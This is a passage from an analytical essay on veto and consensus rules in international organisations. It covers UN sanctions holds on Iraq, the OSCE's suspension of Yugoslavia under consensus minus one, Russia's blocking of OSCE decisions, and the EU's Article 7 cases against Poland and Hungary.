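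The United States placed the great majority of the holds and Britain most of the rest. They were mainly worried about dual-use goods, civilian items such as pumps, chemicals or vehicles that Iraq might also use for weapons or its army. The worry was reasonable, given Iraq's earlier weapons programmes. But the value of contracts on hold grew from less than $2 billion in early 2000 to more than $5 billion in the spring of 2002. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan complained publicly that the holds were harming the humanitarian programme.

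A member risked little by placing a hold. Each hold concerned a single contract, often a technical one, and few people outside the committee would notice it. The default also favoured the objector, because the goods stayed out of Iraq until the question was settled. Holds became politically damaging only when they had accumulated through thousands of separate decisions.

The Security Council dealt with the backlog by changing what the committee had to approve. In December 1999, Resolution 1284 provided for lists of humanitarian goods that could go ahead without the committee's approval. In May 2002, Resolution 1409 introduced a Goods Review List of items with possible military uses. UN experts would check each contract against the list. Contracts with no listed items could proceed without the committee's approval, so members could now object only to listed items.

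The Council later tried time limits too. In its Al-Qaida sanctions committee, a matter should not remain pending for more than six months unless the committee finds that extraordinary circumstances justify more time. Such a limit makes it harder for a member to block a proposal indefinitely by claiming to be still studying it, though a member can still veto the proposal by objecting outright.

### NATO in December 2026

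Members can also stop a text before anyone puts it under silence. In late November 2026, at a closed meeting of NATO ambassadors, Britain and other allies proposed a formal joint statement on Russia's hybrid attacks (sabotage and other hostile acts short of open war). They wanted to send Moscow a clear signal and reassure their own publics. The allies' foreign ministers met in Brussels on 2 December, but NATO issued no such statement.

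The fullest account is Politico's, which the Estonian public broadcaster ERR summarized in an article titled *Politico*. Two diplomats feared that the proposal had lacked support, partly because the United States did not want to endanger peace talks with Russia. The Czech news site EuroZprávy relayed the same explanation. *Консенсус сбили на подлете*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, went further than the diplomats and presented the American position as the main reason. Britain's mission to NATO would not discuss internal talks and the American delegation did not answer Politico's questions, so the claim about Washington's role rests on anonymous sources.

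None of these accounts mentions a silence procedure, so the episode should not count as a broken silence. It looks more like the OSCE practice of shelving a decision that a state has threatened to block. If the sponsors could already tell that an important ally would not agree, a deadline would have done little except make that ally refuse in writing.

At the same meeting, the allies were also divided over a Polish proposal that NATO shoot down Russian cruise missiles over Ukraine before they reached allied territory. Poland had made the proposal after three such missiles came down on its territory in November. Kommersant reported that the idea had already failed to win support at an emergency Council meeting on 23 November. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, then asked his colleagues to consider sending a revised version to NATO's military leaders. US Secretary of State Marco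 Rubio saw no reason for controversy over a narrower plan in which Poland would act alone, but NATO's Secretary General, Mark Rutte, said there was no consensus even on that. Deutschlandfunk's *Brüssel* (2026) also reported that the allies had failed to agree, and that some feared a direct military confrontation with Russia.

Turkey was the reluctant ally on a third question, whether NATO should increase its presence in the Black Sea. Drone attacks on merchant ships there had killed between five and ten Turkish citizens over the previous year, three diplomats told Politico. Turkey still opposed a large NATO response because it did not want to militarize the sea, and ERR reported that the alliance therefore had no mandate to expand its presence. As with the OSCE's vacant chair, no single country was responsible for the deadlock. The United States seems to have been the obstacle to the statement,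 but it was relatively open to the narrower missile plan.

The allies had jointly criticized Russia a few months earlier. NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026), issued on 13 July, strongly condemned Russia's "persistent malicious cyber activities" against allies and partners and called them a threat to allied security. That statement covered only cyber activities, and by December several governments were more worried about escalation. Either difference might explain why the July statement succeeded and the later one did not.

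The December case is also a reason for some caution about the procedure's apparent success rate. A chair who expects an objection has good reason to keep negotiating, or to drop the text, before starting the silence period. Members have therefore already accepted, or nearly accepted, most texts that go under silence. A long record of unbroken silences would show that chairs are good at judging when a text is ready, but it would be much weaker evidence that silence can settle a real dispute.

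### What a deadline can settle

A silence procedure saves time when members broadly agree. It can also get a text adopted when a government dislikes it but does not want to be the one that blocks it, as with Greece in 1999. It fails when a government is willing to object in writing. Members resolved disputes of that kind only by changing something else, such as the wording of the UN declaration, the committee that handled Turkey's request, or the range of Iraqi contracts that needed approval. When they found no such change, as with NATO's statement on hybrid attacks, the reluctant member got the default outcome it preferred.

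## The consensus-minus-one rule and its use against Yugoslavia

States that can't win over an objector may look for a way to proceed without it. The CSCE's members nearly went ahead without Malta in 1983. They adopted the consensus-minus-one rule in January 1992 and used it against Yugoslavia less than four months later.

### Malta in 1983

By July 1983, the CSCE's 35 states had nearly finished a long follow-up meeting in Madrid, and 34 of them were ready to adopt the concluding document. Malta blocked it. In *A Contested Consensus Rule*, the Russian security scholar Andrei Zagorski recounts that the other states considered getting round the objection by each issuing its own statement endorsing the provisions they had already agreed. This would have formally preserved the consensus rule, because the CSCE itself would not have made a decision.

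The 34 never had to carry out the plan, because Malta compromised in September. Malta had already frustrated the other states in July 1973, when the foreign ministers opened the conference, by seeking special status for some southern Mediterranean states. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reportedly threatened to abandon consensus unless Malta gave way.

Separate statements would have given the 34 most of what they wanted, since CSCE commitments were political promises, which a government can make on its own. They would also have left Malta with much less bargaining power, which may be why it settled. But the method works only for promises. Appointing a chair or approving a common budget requires a decision by the whole body.

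Malta was the state that objected, and nobody was accusing it of breaking its commitments. The other states could have used the same method against any state that objected, so in effect they were considering consensus minus any one. The 1992 rule is much narrower, because it removes a state's veto only when that state's own conduct is at issue.

### Paragraph 16 of the Prague Document

The rule came out of the break-up of Yugoslavia. Slovenia and Croatia, two of its six republics, declared independence in June 1991, and fighting followed. The CSCE's Committee of Senior Officials tried to respond, but the Yugoslav delegation kept blocking its texts. In *The Helsinki Process during the CSCE Chairmanship*, which draws on the OSCE's Prague archive and an interview with a Czechoslovak delegate, Augustín (2023) attributes the new rule to this obstruction. Valery Perry (1998) adds a broader reason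 in *The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia*. The CSCE's founders had worried mainly about wars between states, but most conflicts of the early 1990s began inside them, and a government responsible for abuses could veto the response.

The foreign ministers adopted the rule in Prague on 30 and 31 January 1992, as paragraph 16 of a document on the CSCE's institutions (CSCE, *Second Meeting of the Council*, 1992). Any participating state could have blocked it, so Yugoslavia must have let it pass. Its government may have thought the rule's powers were too modest to do it much harm.

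Paragraph 16 is limited to safeguarding human rights, democracy and the rule of law "through peaceful means". It applies to violations of "relevant CSCE commitments", which presumably means commitments in those fields. A government that holds up the budget or vetoes a candidate for chair isn't violating a commitment of that kind, so the rule can't be used to break most of the OSCE's recent deadlocks.

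Either the Council of foreign ministers or the Committee of Senior Officials may use the rule. A British minister told Parliament that an ambassador or a senior foreign ministry official normally represented each state on the committee (Hansard, 1993). The committee acted for the ministers between their meetings, and the Prague Document required it to meet at least every three months. The rule could therefore be used in a crisis without waiting for the ministers' next meeting.

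The violations must be "clear, gross and uncorrected", terms the Prague Document doesn't define. On an ordinary reading, "clear" rules out cases where the facts are in serious doubt, "gross" rules out minor breaches, and "uncorrected" means that the state has had a chance to put things right. The other states, which are also the ones that want to act, decide whether a case meets the test, without a court or independent panel.

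Paragraph 16 allows action, "if necessary", without the consent of "the State concerned", but every other participating state must still agree. This is the accused state's main protection, because a single ally can block action. Russia, for example, has had Belarus on its side since 2022.

Finally, the rule limits the other states to political declarations or "other political steps to apply outside the territory of the State concerned". They can condemn a government or change how they deal with it in their own meetings, but the rule doesn't let them send observers or soldiers across its border. Zagorski stresses that the rule gave the CSCE no means of enforcement. It also didn't change existing CSCE procedures, some of which let a group of states start an inquiry without the target's consent.

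In paragraph 17 the ministers asked a follow-up meeting in Helsinki, due to open that March, to consider how the rule should work in practice. According to Zagorski, the states never pursued this. Paragraph 16 does not specify who may propose action, whether the accused state gets a hearing, how long a measure lasts or how the other states end it.

### Consensus minus two

In Stockholm in December 1992, the ministers made a further exception for disputes between two states. Under this rule, which diplomats call consensus minus two, the Council or the Committee of Senior Officials may direct "any two participating States" to seek conciliation if they have failed to settle their dispute "within a reasonable period of time". Raquel Valls's *The procedures and mechanisms of the OSCE* quotes this condition from the decision.

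In conciliation, outsiders hear both sides and suggest terms, which the parties are normally free to refuse. If two neighbours were arguing over a border crossing, the other states could tell them to begin conciliation, even if neither wanted to. A third state that sided with one of them could still block that order.

This rule requires no finding of wrongdoing and treats the two governments alike, so a government should find it easier to comply with than a condemnation. It also requires much less, because the other states can make the two start talks but can't make them settle.

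At the same meeting the ministers adopted a convention on conciliation and arbitration, which came into force in December 1994. States could choose whether to sign it, but the power to direct conciliation covers any two participating states.

### The decision of 12 May 1992

By spring 1992 the war had spread to Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Yugoslavia consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro. The Committee of Senior Officials held an emergency meeting in Helsinki and on 12 May issued a declaration on Bosnia that condemned those responsible for the fighting and criticized the Belgrade authorities for doing too little to end it.

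The declaration then applied the Prague rule, repeating the words "clear, gross and uncorrected violations". Until 30 June, the committee would take "appropriate action on matters relating to the crisis" without the consent of the Yugoslav delegation.

Perry calls this an initial suspension, but the delegation lost only its veto on matters related to the crisis. It could still attend meetings, speak, and block other decisions. The measure was also due to expire seven weeks later, so Yugoslavia would regain its full veto unless the other states agreed to an extension.

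Paragraph 16 seems to expect the states to judge each action on its merits. The committee went further in May, when it made a single finding and on that basis did not require Yugoslavia's consent for any decision on the crisis for seven weeks. This was practical, since the states would otherwise have had to argue about the violations again before each declaration.

Augustín treats the May declaration as the first use of the rule. However, the Yugoslav scholar Predrag Simic wrote in *The OSCE and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* that the CSCE had already used consensus minus one to admit Slovenia, Croatia and Bosnia as participating states without Yugoslavia's agreement. That would be an odd use of paragraph 16, because admitting a new state isn't a response to a violation. Simic also dated the admission of Slovenia and Croatia to February, but the CSCE's *OSCE Statement on the Nagorno-Karabakh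 Conflict* (1992) records that the ministers welcomed them on 24 March. Yugoslavia may well have disliked these admissions, but there is better evidence that the rule was first used on 12 May.

### Yugoslavia's objection

Yugoslavia put its case to the United Nations the next day. In *Letter dated 13 May 1992 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*, Dragomir Djoric (1992), the country's chargé d'affaires in New York, forwarded a statement from the foreign ministry in Belgrade.

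The ministry called the decision a compromise after several days of hard negotiation over Yugoslavia's "future status and continued membership". Some states had evidently wanted to exclude it altogether. The ministry thanked those who had prevented this and took comfort that the others still recognized Yugoslavia's existence.

The ministry's main complaint was that the CSCE was turning from a forum for dialogue and confidence into "a forum for accusations and punishment". It argued that the absolute application of consensus had set the CSCE apart from other institutions, and that the other participating states were now depriving Yugoslavia of its right to take part in decisions about crises on its own present or former territory. The ministry found it especially painful that this had happened in Helsinki, where in 1975 the participating states had chosen Belgrade to host their first follow-up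 meeting.

The ministry objected to the consensus-minus-one rule itself and did not claim that the committee had broken any rules. It wrote of "strict compliance" with the Prague Document, and explained that because of paragraph 16 Yugoslavia "could neither accept it nor prevent its adoption". The objection was awkward because the Yugoslav government had let the same rule pass in January.

The warning about the CSCE's character is more convincing, because a state that expects only accusations at a meeting has less reason to attend, answer questions or let in observers. CSCE commitments were not legally enforceable, so the other states depended on such cooperation.

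### Exclusion in July

The situation in Bosnia did not improve, and in July the Committee of Senior Officials went much further. Again without Yugoslavia's consent, it barred Yugoslav representatives from the CSCE summit in Helsinki on 9 and 10 July, and from any later meeting until the committee reviewed the matter in mid-October.

The committee most likely suspended Yugoslavia on 7 July, or on 8 July at the latest, though accounts differ. The OSCE's *Japan attends its first Committee of Senior Officials meeting*, a timeline entry, places the decision at the committee's 13th meeting and notes that it kept Yugoslavia out of the summit, so the committee must have acted before 9 July. The catalogue entry for the OSCE's *Journal No. 2 of the 15th CSO Meeting, Prague*, the committee's record of its August session, refers to a decision of 7 July on Bosnia and the rest of the former Yugoslavia.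 A reference in Simic's chapter gives the same date as the last day of the 13th meeting, although Simic himself dates the suspension to 8 July. Perry gives 10 July in her main text and 12 July in a note. Augustín found that the summit confirmed the suspension on 10 July, which probably explains the date in Perry's main text and makes the one in her note too late.

Yugoslavia was now suspended from all CSCE activities but remained a participating state. According to Perry, it still received every CSCE document, kept a pigeonhole for its papers, and could circulate documents to the other delegations. The other states still expected it to honour its commitments and to pay its share of the budget, which was 0.8 percent until 1993 and 0.55 percent after that. It made no payments after 1994, and by August 1998 it owed about 13.3 million Austrian schillings, or roughly a million US dollars.

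The July decision went much further than the May decision, which had removed Yugoslavia's veto on one subject but let it stay and argue its case. In July the other states excluded Yugoslavia from the meetings, so it lost its say on every subject, including those unrelated to Bosnia.

At the summit, the leaders adopted *The Challenges of Change*, which created a High Commissioner on National Minorities and a new forum for military security, and declared the CSCE a regional arrangement under the UN Charter. On the same day, the CSCE's foreign ministers adopted a declaration on Yugoslavia, which Czechoslovakia forwarded to the United Nations in the *Letter dated 16 July 1992 from the Permanent Representative of Czechoslovakia* (1992). Yugoslavia, a founder of the CSCE, took no part in these decisions. Five years later, Simic reported a feeling among Yugoslav authors that returning would be like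 joining a new and unknown organization.

Simic also reported that the Yugoslav government and some European diplomats and security experts criticized the suspension. No CSCE document provided for suspending a state, so in their view the decision had no proper legal or political basis. They thought the CSCE should have kept all its participants together and tried to influence them.

The July decision stretched the consensus-minus-one rule, though whether it broke the rule is arguable. Paragraph 16 permits "other political steps" outside the territory of the state concerned, and keeping a delegation out of a conference hall in Helsinki is literally such a step. But the paragraph was meant to stop a state from blocking the response to its own violations, and it was not obviously meant to take away that state's voice on arms control or the environment as well.

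### The missions to Kosovo, Sandjak and Vojvodina

Excluding Yugoslavia from meetings did not give the CSCE the right to operate inside the country. That limit soon mattered, because the CSCE could be most useful there by watching places where the war might spread. In August 1992 the Committee of Senior Officials decided to send a long-term mission to three parts of Yugoslavia with large minorities: Kosovo, where most people were Albanian; Sandjak, which had a large Muslim population; and Vojvodina, home to many Hungarians. The mission was to promote peace, help avert violence and restore respect for human rights.

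The mission needed Belgrade's permission and got it. Staff arrived in September, and on 28 October the Yugoslav government signed a memorandum regulating their work. This was the CSCE's first long-term mission.

The mission lasted less than a year. Its mandate was renewed once before the Yugoslav government ended it in 1993, citing the country's continued suspension. According to Simic, Yugoslavia was the first state both to accept a mission of this kind and to end one.

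The suspension can't be the whole explanation, because Belgrade was willing to sign the memorandum after more than three months out of the CSCE. It may have hoped that accepting the mission would end its suspension, and lost interest when this didn't happen. In any case, the other states had already used their strongest sanction and had nothing further to take away within the CSCE when Belgrade sent the mission home. They lost their long-term observers in Kosovo.

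### How a three-month measure lasted eight years

The Committee of Senior Officials reaffirmed the suspension in September, November and December 1992 and again in August 1993. Perry lists no later decision to maintain it. The suspension continued, and Simic attributed this to the balance of power in the organization, the war in Bosnia and the unresolved question of Yugoslavia's status at the UN.

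Under the May decision, Yugoslavia would recover its full veto on 30 June unless the other states acted. By the mid-1990s the default had reversed, and Yugoslavia would stay suspended until the other states agreed to let it return. Although the consensus-minus-one rule was designed to stop one state from obstructing all the others, Simic thought that any full member could block Yugoslavia's return. The former Yugoslav republics and Albania were the most likely to try.

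The conditions for return were vague. In July 1992 the committee had asked Belgrade to comply with CSCE principles and cooperate with CSCE missions, and it repeated this at each renewal. In 1993 the Swedish foreign minister, who then chaired the CSCE, told Belgrade in an exchange of letters that the basic condition was to let the mission resume. Belgrade wanted to return before it let the mission back in, and pointed out that every other OSCE mission worked in a participating state.

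A dispute over Yugoslavia's identity made things harder. Slovenia, Croatia, Macedonia and Bosnia had each applied to join as new states, while Serbia and Montenegro had kept old Yugoslavia's seat. The other successor states thought Serbia and Montenegro should have to apply too. Belgrade replied that it claimed to continue the statehood of Serbia and Montenegro, which the great powers had recognized at the Congress of Berlin in 1878, and that it did not claim to be the old federation's sole successor. If Belgrade accepted that it had to apply, it would give up its claim to continuity and allow its neighbours to block its admission.

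The OSCE still had to deal regularly with Yugoslavia's government while it was suspended from the organization's meetings. The Dayton Agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, gave the OSCE the job of arranging regional arms control talks, and Yugoslavia was a party to them. In December 1996, Belgrade invited an OSCE mission led by the former Spanish prime minister Felipe González to look into disputed municipal elections in Serbia.

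As violence grew in Kosovo in 1998, the OSCE and Yugoslavia tried to settle their dispute. An OSCE team visited Yugoslavia from 14 to 22 July to assess the situation, partly so that the OSCE could reconsider the suspension. At talks in Warsaw on 4 August, the Yugoslav delegation proposed that the long-term missions return on the day the suspension ended. This would have settled who had to act first, but the OSCE also wanted Belgrade to accept a new mission by González and go through the normal application procedure. The talks ended without a date for another round.

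In October, five months before NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, the American envoy Richard Holbrooke reached an agreement on Kosovo with the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević. The OSCE was to oversee 2,000 unarmed verifiers in Kosovo while Yugoslavia was still suspended from OSCE meetings. According to Perry, the agreement left Yugoslavia's relationship with the organization undefined.

Milošević fell from power in October 2000, and Yugoslavia rejoined the OSCE on 7 November. The OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State*, which gives that date, describes the suspension as the only time the organization has used consensus minus one. This is accurate if the whole episode counts as one case, but the episode involved at least two separate decisions, in May and July 1992, as well as the renewals.

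Matthias Karádi's chapter on Yugoslavia's return, in the German institute IFSH's annual *OSCE Yearbook*, has "Change of Government in Belgrade" in its title, and the timing supports a link between the two events. Yugoslavia returned about a month after the new government took over, following eight years of fruitless argument about missions and succession.

### Did the suspension work?

Perry concluded in late 1998 that the suspension had "achieved little", except perhaps to give the OSCE the moral high ground. Belgrade had not changed its behaviour much. The fighting in Kosovo made the problem obvious, because the other states kept condemning Yugoslav policy with no Yugoslav delegate present, which Perry compared to preaching to the converted.

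She also set out the case for keeping the suspension. Belgrade was still violating the principles whose breach had led to its suspension, and if the other states let it back without a change in its conduct, other governments might conclude that OSCE commitments meant little. Yugoslavia would also regain its veto and could use it to block OSCE action in the region.

The worry about a Yugoslav veto was reasonable, given how the delegation had behaved before 1992, but it does not justify full exclusion because the May decision had already dealt with it. The better argument is that states had promised to respect human rights, and exclusion visibly penalized a government that had broken those promises on a large scale. Nobody can tell whether this deterred other governments.

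Some governments preferred to leave the suspension in place without debating it. Russia generally favoured bringing Yugoslavia back, while several of Yugoslavia's neighbours questioned its right to the seat, so a formal debate might have ended in an open split and weakened the OSCE in its talks with Belgrade. Perry took this argument seriously but thought it would be a mistake to ignore the issue altogether.

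Her verdict on Belgrade's behaviour seems right, although it sets a high standard. The UN and other bodies had imposed sanctions on Yugoslavia separately, and Perry noted that the suspension had no specific effect on its relations with other organizations. The suspension added little to this much heavier pressure, which also failed to stop the wars for years. Augustín similarly defends the CSCE by observing that neither the UN nor the European Community reversed the course of the conflict during the fighting.

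The rule did better at breaking deadlock. Before May 1992, the Yugoslav delegation could stop the Committee of Senior Officials from adopting a text about the war. Once it lost that power, the committee condemned Belgrade, proposed missions and set conditions. But the committee could not carry out anything that required Belgrade's cooperation, which included most of the measures likely to help people in Kosovo.

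### Perry's alternative

Perry proposed that Yugoslavia apply to the OSCE as a new participating state, as the other successor states had done. The OSCE would judge the application on whether Belgrade accepted its principles, and would treat the return of the missions as a separate question. If admitted, Yugoslavia would immediately have full rights and obligations.

The other states would then raise Kosovo with a Yugoslav representative present. If Yugoslavia used its veto to obstruct them, they could apply consensus minus one, but only to questions about the region. Decisions on everything else would still require Yugoslavia's consent.

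This is close to what the committee had decided on 12 May 1992 and replaced after eight weeks. It has clear advantages over excluding the accused government altogether. The government hears the criticism and has to answer it, and it still has something to lose in the organization. The other states can also still impose a further sanction. Even if Belgrade had refused to let the missions back in, the other states would have been no worse off than in 1998, when it was refusing anyway.

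The main danger is the kind of retaliation Schlager warned about. Under Perry's plan, Yugoslavia could have held up the budget or senior appointments until the other states stopped overriding it on Kosovo. The arrangement in May and June 1992 was probably too brief to test this. Exclusion removes the danger completely, which may be part of its appeal to the remaining states.

The plan would also have needed Yugoslavia's neighbours to agree twice, first to admit the country and then to override it. They had reason to be reluctant about admission but to agree readily to the override.

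Perry also had more modest advice, which was easier to follow, in case the OSCE kept the suspension. She wanted the Permanent Council to explain what it hoped to achieve, list the exact terms Yugoslavia had to meet, and set a date for reviewing the decision. The May decision had a firm end date and the July decision had a review date, but after 1993 the suspension had neither.

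## Why the rule has not been used again

The OSCE's participating states have not used consensus minus one against anyone since Yugoslavia. The rule leaves the other 56 states' vetoes in place, so one reliable ally can block action against an accused state.

Schlager observed in *The Consensus Rule* that a country can often find at least one ally, "and usually a few more". She also thought many governments were reluctant to take such an extraordinary step against a state they wanted to keep at the table. Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart, because governments rarely propose a measure they expect an ally of the target to block, and so seldom have to show whether they would have supported it.

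Accusing the ally as well doesn't solve the problem, because paragraph 16 lifts only the veto of "the State concerned", in the singular. The other states would have to decide on the two offenders separately, and each offender could veto the decision against the other. The consensus-minus-two rule doesn't help either, because it only lets ministers send two states in a dispute to conciliation. According to the OSCE, they have never done so.

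### Russia and Belarus

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a clear, gross and uncorrected violation on almost any reading of those words. The German OSCE scholar Wolfgang Zellner thought the Yugoslav precedent would formally justify suspending Russia, but he doubted that Belarus and the other members of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance, would agree (summarized in Friesendorf and Kartsonaki 2023, in *OSCE Insights 2022*). Yugoslavia had no comparable allies to protect it in 1992.

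On 28 June 2022 Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, called for Russia's suspension at an OSCE security conference. He said that Russia had violated all ten principles of the Helsinki Final Act, the CSCE's founding declaration of 1975, and that the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organization, had already expelled it. In *Statement by Ukraine at the opening session*, Kuleba (2022) answered those who said the OSCE had no suspension mechanism by urging the states to create a precedent: "Set up a procedure and get them out."

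OSCE diplomats answered that adopting a new procedure would need consensus, so Russia and its allies would probably veto it. *Ukraine calls for suspending Russia from the OSCE* (Liechtenstein, 2022) also quoted a diplomatic source who thought Ukraine mainly wanted to start a discussion about protecting the organization from being held hostage by a single state in the future.

Experts and diplomats, not Belarus itself, predicted that Belarus would object to suspending Russia, but they had good reason to. Belarus had supported the invasion. In April 2022, only Russia and Belarus criticized a report on war crimes in Ukraine when the Permanent Council debated it, according to *The Moscow Mechanism of the OSCE* (Benedek, 2025). The experts also expected Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to oppose expulsion. Those four were less certain to do so, but Russia needed only one other state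 to object.

Ukraine also sought a rule change in the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, where legislators from the participating states meet and generally decide by majority. Its delegation submitted an amendment to the assembly's rules that would expel a country for aggression against another participating state. Media Center Ukraine's *Ukraine asks for changes to the OSCE Rules of Procedure* reports that the Ukrainian legislator Yevheniia Kravchuk thought Russia and Belarus could be kept out of the next session so that the aggressor could not block the change, but worried that Russia would put pressure on other delegations. The SHR Monitor, a website that covers the OSCE, reported that Russia suspended its own participation in the assembly in July 2024. None of this affected Russia's veto in the Permanent Council, where governments make the organization's decisions.

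### The case for keeping Russia in

Belarus may never have needed to object, because few governments were asking for Russia's removal. Several Western diplomats told Stephanie Liechtenstein in 2022 that there was little support for expulsion. Most states apparently still preferred to keep a forum for talking to Russia, even if that meant a much smaller OSCE.

The American scholar P. Terrence Hopmann argued that an OSCE without Russia could not help negotiate an end to the war or carry out the resulting agreement. Cassis made a similar case at Lugano in December 2026. He accepted that the OSCE could not end the war alone but said, according to ABC Color, that its expertise and instruments could help carry out a peace agreement. William Hill, another contributor to *OSCE Insights 2022*, feared that excluding Russia would make it a "perpetual disruptor".

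Russia's critics also found its presence useful. On the day of the invasion, 47 states used a special meeting of the Permanent Council to support Ukraine and defend OSCE principles, according to the UK Government's *OSCE has been an important platform to hold Russia to account*. They could have condemned the invasion without Russia in the room, but then no Russian delegate would have had to listen or reply. Perry had made the same complaint about the meetings on Kosovo.

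Experts disagreed about whether Russia might leave the OSCE anyway. Arie Bloed, a longtime observer of the organization, thought an attempt to suspend Russia would probably lead it to withdraw. Zellner doubted that Russia would walk out on its own initiative, because its allies would probably stay and its isolation would be obvious. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni was less confident that Russia would stay, and cited Germany's departure from the League of Nations in 1933.

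By late 2026 the argument about dialogue had weakened. Neither Marco Rubio nor his Russian counterpart, Sergei Lavrov, went to Lugano, and their governments sent more junior officials. Hopmann's argument about a future peace agreement has held up better, because such an agreement would probably need monitors whom both sides would let in.

### What Russia has blocked

Russia closed the OSCE's operations in Ukraine by refusing to renew them. The largest was the Special Monitoring Mission, which had observed the conflict since 2014. In *The OSCE as Sisyphus*, Remler (2021) counted more than 700 monitors from 44 states across the OSCE's peace operations in Ukraine. In *Russia blocks decision on the mandate extension of OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission*, the British ambassador, Bush (2022), criticized Russia on 31 March 2022 for blocking the mission's extension.

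The office of the Project Co-ordinator in Ukraine closed too, three months later. The states had set it up by consensus in 1999, and it worked on issues including demining, human trafficking and media freedom, according to the Polish Government's *OSCE Chairman-in-Office and Secretary General announce upcoming closure of Project Co-ordinator*. In a statement quoted by TASS (2022), Zbigniew Rau, Poland's foreign minister and the OSCE's chair that year, blamed the closure on "the position of the Russian Federation".

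In both cases the default favoured Russia. Russia had used the same default after its 2008 war with Georgia, when it blocked the renewal of the OSCE mission there. Even when Russia agreed to a mission, its veto affected the terms. Remler notes that it accepted the monitors in 2014 on the condition that they stay out of Crimea.

Russia also blocked the 2022 budget, although Armenia and Azerbaijan obstructed it too, as they had obstructed budgets in earlier years. Russia was not paying its full share either. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) reported that Ukraine's mission in Vienna, which is not a neutral source, put Russia's arrears at almost €22 million at the end of 2025.

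The participating states have repeatedly struggled to agree on appointments. After Russia and Belarus rejected Estonia as chair for 2024, the other states turned to Malta, the lone objector of 1983. The Permanent Council cleared the way for Malta only in late November 2023, about five weeks before the term began. By September 2024 the organization faced another leadership vacuum. In December 2025 foreign ministers met in Vienna and failed to agree on a budget or on a chair for 2027 (Stephanie Liechtenstein, *Ministerial Council lays bare the OSCE's mounting challenges and struggle for relevance*, 2025).

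A year later at Lugano, Switzerland offered a package under which Azerbaijan would take the chair in 2027 and Norway, Austria and Armenia in the following years, according to ABC Color. Russia had not fully agreed to the package, which would have required it to accept Norway, a NATO member, as chair.

Russia's success may also have encouraged other states to copy it. *Consensus Denied*, a 2017 paper by Hand, Helwig and Schlager, advisers to the US Helsinki Commission, said that Russia was regularly the only dissenter and that other states, seeing this work, were "tempted to play the same game". The vetoes from Turkey and the European Union over the chair fit that warning, though both had their own disputes with the candidates and may have vetoed them anyway.

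### Working round the vetoes

The other states have kept much of the OSCE running by moving work to places where Russia's consent isn't needed. The monthly interim budgets paid for existing work but did not allow new projects.

For Ukraine they went outside the common budget. In October 2022, after the field offices had closed, the SHR Monitor reported a support programme worth €28.7 million. Individual governments fund it voluntarily, so a veto on the budget can't stop it. Ukraine's mission said in 2026 that voluntary contributions funded all OSCE projects in the country, at about €10 million a year, and that the projects would continue despite the cuts. Ukraine was paying less than €0.5 million a year into the common budget.

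Zellner wanted the OSCE to use this method more widely, and to pay for some of its permanent institutions with voluntary contributions if Russia blocked their funding. That would protect their work from a single hostile government, but they would then depend on a few donor states. Small states would also have little say over programmes that others chose to fund.

Voluntary funding also can't replace the consent of whoever controls the territory. Ukraine welcomed the support programme, so donors could run projects in the territory Ukraine controlled, but they could not have used the programme to send monitors to the Russian side of the front. Donors can't appoint the OSCE's chair either.

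### Article 7 of the EU Treaty

The European Union also has a procedure that gives the accused state no vote at any stage, and it has run into the same second-objector problem. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union applies when a member threatens the Union's basic values, such as the rule of law. Four-fifths of the governments in the Council can find a clear risk of a serious breach. Before ministers can suspend any of the country's rights, including its vote, the other national leaders must agree unanimously that a serious and persistent breach exists. The ministers then decide by a qualified majority (a large majority weighted by population). Both findings also need the European Parliament's consent.

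EU institutions have started the Article 7 procedure twice. The European Commission began a case against Poland in 2017, and the Parliament began one against Hungary in 2018. Under Article 7, neither government could vote in its own case, but each could still veto sanctions against the other. The Polish government, led by the Law and Justice party, and Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary each promised to do so. Neither case reached the sanctions stage.

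The Polish case closed in May 2024, after a coalition under Donald Tusk had replaced the Law and Justice government. Hungary had lost its original protector, but by then it had another in Robert Fico, who had returned as Slovakia's prime minister in late 2023 and said he would not agree to take away Hungary's vote. In a group of 27 governments, an election in one country can replace an ally that the target has lost in another.

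The second objector is only part of the explanation. A single ally could not have blocked the four-fifths finding of a clear risk, yet ministers held hearings on both countries for years without voting on such a finding. Many governments were evidently reluctant to condemn a fellow member even when they did not need its allies' consent. Schlager's second explanation for the OSCE's inaction seems to apply here as well.

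Hungary's case is now moving towards closure because its government has changed too. Orbán's successor, Péter Magyar, has been revising Orbán-era laws. LB.ua, following up on Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026), reported in September that the Parliament planned to send a mission to Hungary in late October and then prepare a report. Some officials expected the report to recommend closure as early as December, but Tineke Strik, the Dutch legislator responsible for the file, expected it in early 2027. One remaining issue was that the new government had not repealed a law restricting children's access to material about homosexuality and gender transition.

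Closing the case in the Parliament takes a two-thirds majority, which is 480 of its 719 members if all of them vote. The centre-right European People's Party, which includes Magyar's Tisza party, has 184 seats and called for closure in its *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*. Conservative and far-right groups that always opposed the procedure have nearly 200 more. Together they are about a hundred votes short, so they need many of the social democrats and liberals.

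The Commission cannot end the case itself. On 13 October 2026 the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, praised Hungary's progress but said the decision belonged to the Parliament, which had started the procedure, or to the Council, which could finish its discussions. The Ukrainian news site European Pravda (2026) noted that Hungary was then the only member still facing the procedure.

### The Moscow Mechanism

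Both rules require nearly every government to agree before anything happens. A small minority of OSCE states can start another procedure, the Moscow Mechanism, under which independent experts investigate alleged human rights violations. The states adopted it by consensus in 1991.

If a state refuses to invite such experts, another state can start an investigation with the support of at least five others. For a particularly serious threat to human rights commitments, a state with nine supporters can use a faster route that skips the usual preliminary questions. Acting against Russia by consensus minus one would require the agreement of 56 governments, whereas the Moscow Mechanism requires six, or ten by the faster route.

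Once a group has started the procedure, fixed deadlines keep it moving. The requesting states choose one expert from a standing list, and the accused state has six days to choose another. The two experts then agree on a third. If the accused state refuses to take part, the first expert works alone. No expert may come from the requesting states or the accused state.

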